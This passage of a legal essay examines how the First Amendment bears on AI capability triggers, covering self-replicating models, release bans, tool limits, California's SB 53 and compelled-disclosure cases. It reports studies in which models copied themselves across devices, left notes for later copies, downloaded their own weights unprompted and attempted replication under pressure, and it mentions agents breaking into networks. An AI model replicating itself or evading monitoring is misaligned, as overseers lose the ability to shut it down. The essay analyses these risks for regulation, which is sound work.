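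*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study Anthropic published in October 2026, found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps of self-replication on household devices but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole process in a simplified test. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. A model replicating this way would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over a period of days, but it could not be switched off from one central place.

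### What the tests leave out

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, told his followers that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed." According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the testers launched the program, told it to spread and left the target machines without a login. The instruction to spread matters little to a capability trigger, which concerns what a model can do when it tries. The lack of a login matters more, because a real replicator would often need to get past one. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers removed some security steps. Saxton quotes the Anthropic researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

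Air and colleagues did include the break-in, but each of their targets had one easily exploited flaw and no defenses. The newest models can probably do better, since GPT-6.2 Astra got through the much harder Zero Energy network. However, its task there was to take control of the network, which did not require leaving a running copy of itself behind.

Persistence is the least tested part of the chain. None of the eight milestones that Air and colleagues tracked measured whether a copy could survive an attempt to remove it. The milestones also did not require the agent to earn money or rent a server, which is how a replicator might get computing power without breaking into one. No closed model in their study stole its own weights from its developer, which would probably be the hardest step for the most capable models.

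The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when testers put them under operational pressure. These findings are compatible because the pressure gave the models a reason to replicate, so the study did not measure spontaneous behavior. For now, the more immediate danger seems to be people deliberately releasing a self-replicating system. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), and it spread through most of a contained test network.

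### No audience, but perhaps no crime

When a model copies itself to another machine, that machine stores the file and runs it without anyone having to understand the weights or believe anything. The danger would be the same if the model had learned only from poetry. An agent might lie to a cloud company to get a server, but a trigger based on a running copy would apply however the agent got the server.

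In one respect, however, replication is a harder case for the government than hacking. One question from *Chiles* is whether the speech is tied to a crime, as it is in a break-in. But an agent that rents a server with its operator's money and copies weights that anyone may lawfully copy may not break any existing law. The government would then have to rely on its two other arguments, both strong, that the First Amendment does not cover the copying at all or that the law is unrelated to content.

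The harm from self-replication is also less visible, because a copy on a rented server may not have hurt anybody yet. The danger is that nobody will be able to shut it down if it does something harmful later. That is a good reason to act early, but even under intermediate scrutiny the government would need evidence of a real danger. A replication trigger is easier to classify as a rule about action, but the evidence for a hacking trigger is stronger, because hacking has actual victims, while the evidence on replication is mostly laboratory demonstrations and forecasts.

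### How far does Sorrell's sentence go?

A developer could still argue that self-replication is speech under the literal words of *Sorrell*. On this argument, weights are information about patterns in the training data, so a model that makes another set of them creates information, and a model that sends them to another machine disseminates it.

On that reading, every act of copying a file is speech, including backing up a payroll database or spreading a computer virus. Viruses could still be illegal, because the First Amendment does not protect all the speech it covers. But governments would need a First Amendment defense for every rule on how companies store, move or delete data. Justice Kennedy very probably did not mean that. He was summarizing cases about materials such as beer labels, which give people information, and the pharmacy records in *Sorrell* helped salespeople decide what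 to say to doctors.

The natural limit is that disseminating information means making it available to people. The Supreme Court has not stated this limit, but it fits the Third Circuit's reading of the earlier cases in *Defense Distributed*, where the purpose of sharing the information mattered. Software can process information before people read it, as it did when data miners turned raw pharmacy records into reports, but self-replication does not end with people reading the information.

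Machines can use information much as people do, so the limit should not rest on the idea that they never do. In Anthropic's experiments, some small models left notes for later copies of themselves. According to Nolan, the first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time, while some later generations completed it 84% of the time. The notes gave the next copy useful information, as a colleague's advice would, but had no human reader. If courts based First Amendment coverage on whether a recipient learns something, they would have to cover these notes, even though neither the model that wrote them nor the copy that read them has rights.

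The developer has a better argument about what the copies might do next. A copy could run a chatbot that people enjoy, and those people would have an interest in its answers. The weights would then resemble the ink in *Sorrell*, a material that carries speech. But a replication trigger does not single out models for what they tell people. It would apply because a model copies itself, just as the law in *Arcara* applied because prostitution took place at the bookstore. The ink argument would be much stronger if a legislature restricted copying only by models that criticize the government.

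Somebody might also release a self-copying model as a protest, perhaps to show that governments cannot control AI. That person would have a real claim to be expressing something, as did the man who burned his draft card in *O'Brien*. A First Amendment defense would probably fail for the same reason his did, since the law would apply to uncontrolled copying regardless of its message.

### When a developer publishes the weights

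Publishing weights differs from self-replication because a developer offers the weights to people. Researchers can use them to study how the model works, look for flaws and retrain it for a new purpose. Hardly anyone reads the numbers directly, but astronomers also use software to study raw telescope data. A developer who publishes weights for researchers therefore has a much better claim to be disseminating information than a model that copies itself, though courts have not decided whether that claim succeeds.

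A law can restrict an AI agent's use of a file of model weights without restricting the publication of the same file. Air and colleagues found that some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models, instead of copying them from their own machines, although nobody had suggested it. Publishing the weights there made them available to anyone who wanted to study or use them, while the agents' download was a step in replication.

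A government might want to restrict publication anyway, because nobody can recall published weights. It would probably rely on *Corley*, but a small language model, unlike DeCSS, has many lawful uses, such as controlling the lights in a house. If Zhou and Freeman's forecast is right, a ban triggered by replication ability could soon cover many of the small models that people download for ordinary purposes. Such a ban would be hard to defend even under intermediate scrutiny. A rule against releasing a model together with a harness built to spread it might be easier to defend.

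### Can a trigger rely on component tests?

A trigger that requires a completed chain is clear, but it may come too late. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 6 of 37 attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 three months later. Testing each model before release would detect that increase, but regulators and developers would have little time to prepare for it. A model with published weights that narrowly fails at release may also succeed later, when somebody retrains it or gives it better tools.

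Lawmakers might therefore prefer a trigger based on component abilities. Most tests of these abilities still measure what a model does. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, has models carry out five tasks with ordinary computer tools and combines the results into a single score. Testers can check whether a model has started a program on another machine without judging the content of an explanation. A component test like this should keep most of the constitutional advantages of a test of the whole chain.

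But success at individual components poorly predicts success at the whole chain. The larger Qwen3.5-122B model gained full control of the target in 64% of Palisade's runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. Another Qwen model gained control in 36% of its runs and never produced a copy. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that even a perfect score on RepliBench's components would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world. A trigger based on components would thus impose duties on many models that cannot replicate. It would also cover useful skills, since customers pay for agents that can rent servers and install software. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would consider both problems.

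Tests of knowledge are riskier under the First Amendment. A regulator might ask a model how to install a language model on a new server and count a good answer toward the trigger. The government could argue that this is like a written driving test, in which the state grades applicants' answers to regulate driving and doesn't restrict speech about road signs.

The comparison holds only if the consequences also concern action. A learner who answers well is allowed to drive, but a developer whose model answers well takes on new legal duties. The developer could avoid those duties by training the model to explain servers less well, and its users would lose those explanations. If a high score were enough to block a release, the law would burden the model's answers because of their subject, and a court could reasonably treat it as content-based. Calling the score a measure of "replication" would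 not help, just as calling conversation "treatment" did not help Colorado.

A knowledge test is much easier to defend as a way to decide which models need closer testing. A high score would lead only to a test of what the model can do, and a model that could not perform the tested tasks would face no further duties. A developer could still object to the cost, but the law would not keep a model off the market because of its answers.

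Anthropic's policy once treated replication similarly. According to Air and colleagues, the company first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for one of its stricter levels of safeguards. In 2024, it changed this to a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI also moved replication to a research category that no longer holds up releases. A legislature that wants early warning therefore cannot count on these policies.

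A statute could bring back the checkpoint in a more definite form. If a model succeeded at the component tasks, its developer would have to test it on the whole chain. Only a model that completed the chain would trigger heavier duties, such as stronger security for its weights or limits on its access to outside machines. This would give less warning than restricting every model that succeeded at the component tasks. But the heaviest duties would apply only where the government could point to something the model did, and developers would know in advance which result would trigger them.

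## A trigger applied to a general-purpose model: California's SB 53

California already has a law that lists weapons advice, hacking and loss of control as dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The Act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its list of dangers is a useful starting point for a law that bases duties on what a model can do, although SB 53 itself does not.

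### The definition of catastrophic risk

The Act is concerned with single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to such an incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, adds that the incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

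- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

The weapons item describes an informational capability, at least when the assistance consists of advice, while the items on unsupervised conduct and loss of control describe functional capabilities. The phrase about oversight is close to the idea of human intercession, though the drafters were presumably thinking about who controls a model, not about free speech.

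The definition excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if the information is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Repeating a textbook passage about nerve agents therefore does not count as a catastrophic risk under this definition. This limits the weapons item to roughly what the model adds beyond public sources, which is what an uplift trial measures when its control group has internet access.

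The exclusion's scope depends on the word "form". Every fact in a synthesis route might appear in some scientific paper, but a model that collects the facts and adapts them to a user's equipment supplies something no single paper does. A developer would say that the information is public, and the state could answer that the assembled instructions are not public.

The exclusion gives little protection to a developer whose agent hacks. When an agent enters a hospital's network by a well-known method, the risk comes from the entry, not from the information in its commands. Under the Act, public availability therefore reduces concern only when the danger comes from what people learn.

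### What the definition does in the Act

The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it reserves its main duties for those that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A model's ability to hack does not affect coverage, so the Act excludes models below the computing threshold even if they hack well.

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what covered companies have to write about. A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. Covered developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Act does not let the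 state block a release.

An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence for later policy. In November 2026, the report described the state as still making its first choices about implementation, such as how detailed the frameworks should be.

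SB 53 has capability triggers, but developers write them. Each framework must describe the thresholds its developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer must comply with its framework. If a company promises not to release a model above some threshold, the state can enforce that promise. But the company can change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

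The harm threshold is so high that it excludes some of the best evidence about functional capabilities. Anthropic's four accidental break-ins would probably not count as critical safety incidents, because nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those cases.

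### Three drafts of a trigger

Suppose California decided to go further and bar the release of a dangerous model until its developer satisfied a regulator that it was safe. The legislature would then need a true capability trigger, and it could adapt one from the definition. Three possible drafts compare as follows:

| | "Provides weapons assistance" | "Performs weapons planning" | "Completes an intrusion without human direction" |
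|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Probably covered, since people receive the information | The same, unless machines carry out the plan | Probably not covered, since a server receives the commands |
| Content | Depends on the subject of the answer | Depends on the subject of the plan | Depends on whether the agent gets in |
| Purpose | To prevent attacks by limiting what people can learn | The same | To prevent break-ins, whatever the agent writes |
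| Risk it misses | A model that makes a weapon without advising anyone | Help with an experiment that has gone wrong | Weapons advice, and flaws explained to human attackers |

The draft on assistance openly regulates information, so the state should expect strict scrutiny. The state could improve its chances by keeping the words "expert-level" and the exclusion for public information, which keep the law from covering ordinary chemistry lessons. The law would still be content-based, because officials applying the exclusion would have to compare a model's answers with what is in libraries and on the internet.

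The verb in the draft on planning does not help it, for the same reason Colorado's "treatment" label failed in *Chiles*. The draft also covers less of the danger. A novice whose cells keep dying needs help working out why, and that help is not obviously planning. Requiring the model to carry out the plan by operating laboratory equipment would improve the draft, but the trigger would then be one for automated laboratories and would no longer cover advice.

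The intrusion draft is the safest under the First Amendment, though the phrase "without human direction" needs careful wording. In SB 53, a similar phrase describes the harmful incident itself. An attack on a hospital could therefore fall outside the Act's item on unsupervised conduct, however much damage it did, if a criminal supervised the AI agent throughout. A capability trigger can avoid this by applying the phrase to the test. Testers would give the model a goal and leave it alone. If it broke in, the duties would apply even if most customers would supervise the model, because a model that can break in alone can also do so under supervision.

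That draft also leaves the most risk uncovered. A legislature that adopted it alone would leave all the weapons risk to other laws and to developers' own policies. It could enact the assistance and intrusion drafts together but should put them in separate sections, each with its own findings, so that a court could strike down one and keep the other.

### One model that both talks and acts

Even with the intrusion draft, a developer could concede that hacking is not speech and still object that a ban on releasing the model also blocks all the other information people would have received from it. This objection is the hardest to answer because it accepts the line between informational and functional capabilities and concerns the consequence of the trigger instead.

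#### O'Brien's test

The usual starting point is *United States v. O'Brien*, the draft card case. The Supreme Court assumed that burning the card was expressive, but upheld the ban on destroying draft cards because it met four requirements. The ban was within the government's constitutional power, it furthered an important interest, that interest was unrelated to suppressing expression, and the effect on speech was "no greater than is essential" to the interest. The Court thought the cards helped the draft system run, for example by letting a man prove he had registered, and that this was true whatever a person meant by burning one.

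A release ban based on completed intrusions should meet the first three requirements. States routinely regulate dangerous products, preventing break-ins is an important interest, and that interest would be the same for a hacking program that produces no readable text.

The fourth requirement is harder to meet, even in the relaxed form that courts now apply under intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The law was content-neutral, but the state had not shown that it seriously tried less intrusive measures. If California banned a model that millions of people wanted to talk to, the developer would ask what less intrusive measures the state had tried first.

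#### Arcara v. Cloud Books

In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the adult bookstore case, the Supreme Court refused to apply *O'Brien*. New York's highest court had applied it and ruled for the store, reasoning that closing the premises for up to a year went further than necessary to stop prostitution there. Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that burning a draft card had an expressive element and prostitution does not. He reasoned that if a law applies because of conduct with no expressive element, the First Amendment does not come into play just because the offender also sells books. Any punishment can incidentally limit speech, as when an imprisoned thief can no longer speak freely in public.

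This is the government's best argument, since a break-in, like prostitution, is not expressive. If courts accepted it, a release ban would need no First Amendment justification.

The comparison has two weak points beyond the risk that an AI statute singles out a medium of expression. First, Burger noted that the bookstore's owners could sell the same books elsewhere, but a developer barred from releasing its model cannot offer that model's answers elsewhere. Second, the books had nothing to do with the prostitution, whereas the same weights that can be used for hacking also produce answers to questions, so the state cannot block the weights' release without also blocking those answers.

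Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in a concurrence that the First Amendment would matter if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a store because of its books. The bookstore eventually won, because New York's highest court ruled for it again under the state constitution. A California law would likewise have to satisfy the free speech guarantee in California's constitution.

#### TikTok v. Garland

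The most recent of these cases, *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), is also the closest in scale. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, and many posted their own videos there. Congress had barred American companies from distributing or hosting the app unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of it in the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

In *TikTok*, the Court said it had never set out a clear framework for laws that regulate non-expressive activity but fall mainly on people engaged in expression, and it did not set one out there. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and chose intermediate scrutiny because Congress's aim, keeping China from collecting Americans' personal data, was unrelated to what anyone posted. The Court also allowed Congress to act on reasonable predictions without complete evidence.

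*TikTok* shows that a law can survive even if it takes away a service that huge numbers of people use to speak and listen. A state defending a release ban would argue that its concern about intrusions is as unrelated to content as the government's concern in *TikTok*, and would point to actual break-ins.

But the Court called its decision narrow and relied on a foreign adversary's control of the app, and most AI companies could say that no foreign adversary controls them. ByteDance could also have kept the app available by selling it. A release ban would resemble that law more closely if a developer could end the ban by adding safeguards than if it could do so only by making the model worse at programming.

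The case also bears on laws with mixed motives. The government had defended the law partly as a way to stop China from secretly manipulating what users saw, which sounds much more like a concern about content. The justices upheld the law without relying on that rationale because they believed Congress would have passed it to protect data alone. A statute that banned models, in a single sentence, both for hacking and for giving weapons advice would invite a dispute about which concern explained the ban.

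Under these cases, intermediate scrutiny is the most likely test for a release ban based on intrusions. The state might avoid First Amendment scrutiny under *Arcara*, but a court would probably hesitate to say that withholding a general-purpose model from the whole public raises no free speech issue.

### A release ban and a limit on tools

The state could instead let the developer release the model as a chatbot and restrict only the model's access to tools that can run commands on outside machines. People could still read its answers. They would lose an agent that does things for them, such as repairing a website, but that loss has much less to do with speech. The rule should not restrict tools that mainly help people read and write, such as web search and document editing.

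Whether a tool limit works depends on how the developer offers the model. In a chat app, the company controls the tools, and a user who wanted to attack a network would have to copy commands and results back and forth by hand. With an API, a customer who receives only text can supply the tools by writing a short program that runs the text as commands and sends back the results. The company would then have to check who its customers are or watch for such use. A tool limit has almost no effect once the model's weights are published.

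For a model that runs on the company's own machines, the tool limit is therefore a less intrusive measure of the kind that mattered in *McCullen*. The state would have to explain why that limit was inadequate before banning release altogether. It might have a good explanation, such as customers repeatedly defeating the controls, but it would need evidence.

For published weights, the state can give that explanation at once, because no control is reliable after publication. Its case would be strongest if it restricted only the publication of the weights and let the company offer the model as a chatbot. The public could still get the model's answers, much as Cloud Books' customers could have bought the same books at another address. The restriction would still burden researchers who want to study the weights and people who want to run the model privately. The state could reduce the burden on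 researchers by allowing supervised access.

A licensing rule also needs clear standards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a content-neutral permit system for large events in parks, but said such a system must give officials adequate standards and allow effective review in court. A completed intrusion in a specified test is a fairly clear standard, unlike a judgment that a model is "safe enough."

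### What scholars' positions imply for the line

The value of a functional trigger depends partly on how the First Amendment treats AI output. The line between informational and functional capabilities matters least if Salib is right that outputs are not protected speech. A legislature could then choose among the three drafts on practical grounds, though the listeners' interests that he acknowledges would still matter.

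Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), are inclined to think that the output is protected. In their view, the companies that create AI programs may have some rights in it, but the more important rights belong to users, who receive the output and use it in their own speech. If so, the line between informational and functional capabilities matters a great deal. The draft on assistance interferes with output that users have a right to receive, whereas an agent's commands to a hospital server neither inform users nor express anything on their behalf. A ban on releasing a model that can carry out such an attack would still affect users, since they would also lose its use as a chatbot.

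Barthold also argues for First Amendment protection and puts more weight on the developer's editorial choices. Under this argument, the developer has its own objection to a release ban, because the ban suppresses a product whose manner and judgment the developer has shaped. The argument doesn't obviously give the developer a right to let the model break into networks.

An argument in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, goes further and treats language models as pure speech. If that is right, releasing a model is like publishing a book, and a ban on release restricts speech no matter what triggered it. The state could then no longer defend the intrusion draft by arguing that the First Amendment does not cover it. It could still argue that the draft is content-neutral, as the law in *Corley* was, but the pure-speech label is meant to resist that argument by denying that a model's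 function can be considered separately from its speech. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, took the opposite position in Lawfare in 2024, arguing that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute machine-learning models.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's view seems the soundest basis for drafting because it does not require anyone to find thought in a model's weights. It explains why a chatbot's answer matters to free speech and why an intrusion into a computer network does not. The pure speech argument has trouble accounting for the intrusion, since a book does not enter a network by itself. Salib may be right about speakers, but a legislature that relied on him would lose its weapons law if courts based First Amendment coverage on listeners.

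### When the duty is to report

SB 53 avoids the problem of a release ban because it does not keep any model from anyone. But most of its duties require companies to write something, and the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. A law with a purely functional trigger can still raise a speech question because of what it makes the developer do.

#### xAI's challenge to A.B. 2013

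xAI's suit over A.B. 2013 is the main test of compelled disclosure by AI companies. The law requires them to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including the sources of the datasets and whether the company bought or licensed them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls it modest on its face but thinks the suit is worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews.

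On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused to block the law, in an opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, such as by showing whether a model was trained on medical data. He considered the very lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which applies to some purely factual disclosures, but thought the Supreme Court had mostly confined it to misleading advertising. He therefore used intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not that it was likely to win.

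xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court had published no decision by November 28, and the law remained in effect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

The two sides disagree about which level of scrutiny applies. In a brief to the Supreme Court in another case, xAI (2026) argued that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle. California's attorney general told the appeals court that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for limits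 on government power over speech, sided with the state. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* says governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could nullify other transparency laws, including future ones. The title overstates what this appeal alone can do, since the court is deciding only whether to grant temporary relief. But a ruling that such disclosure requirements are subject to strict scrutiny would give SB 53's opponents a strong argument.

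#### Facts and predictions

Nine days before the hearing, another Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, about two California climate laws. The judges divided, and their ruling was also preliminary. One law requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions. Applying intermediate scrutiny, the majority held that California could probably require figures for a company's own operations and the energy it buys, because these are facts that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's statement that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets".

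However, the court thought emissions by a company's suppliers and customers were too loosely connected to the company's own business for disclosures about them to count as commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law would probably fail. A trial judge must now decide whether the rest of the emissions law can stand without it.

The other law, which requires reports on the financial risks of climate change, also failed strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law made companies predict matters such as future legislation and reputational damage, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court thought this compelled companies to express subjective opinions on a politically contested subject.

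This reasoning helps California in the xAI case, because a summary of training data consists mostly of facts about the company's own product. It is less favorable to parts of SB 53. A model's release date, intended uses, and test results, such as how many times it broke into a test network, are facts about the product. But a catastrophic risk assessment is closer to the climate risk report, because it is an estimate of how likely a disaster is and may depend on what other people will do with the model.

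The distinction between informational and functional capabilities is somewhat useful here too. A developer can report a completed intrusion without predicting anyone's behavior, but it can't assess the danger of weapons advice without also guessing who will ask, what they will understand and whether they will act. This difference is only partial, because an uplift trial also produces facts, and claims about future hacking are also predictions.

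*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), an earlier decision, shows the same danger more directly. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that required online services to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content and to give the state those assessments on request. The court applied strict scrutiny because the rule made companies give opinions about harmful speech. An SB 53 assessment of weapons advice is somewhat similar, although a casualty estimate is less a matter of opinion than a judgment about what content harms children.

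SB 53's quarterly summaries are harder to treat as commercial speech than the other disclosures, because they go confidentially to a state office and so do not help customers choose a product or investors value a company. California would have to argue that a confidential safety report is an ordinary part of regulating a dangerous business. It could add that SB 53 lets companies choose their own methods and thresholds and does not make them endorse the state's view of AI.

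A light duty can therefore be harder to defend than a heavier one. If a model completes an intrusion, an order to isolate the company's test network compels no speech. An order to publish an opinion on whether the model could cause a catastrophe would compel speech and might face strict scrutiny, even though the same intrusion triggered it. The climate ruling suggests that California would be safer requiring developers to hand over their test results and having its own experts make the predictions, because the court named the state's own estimates as a less burdensome alternative to compelled ones.
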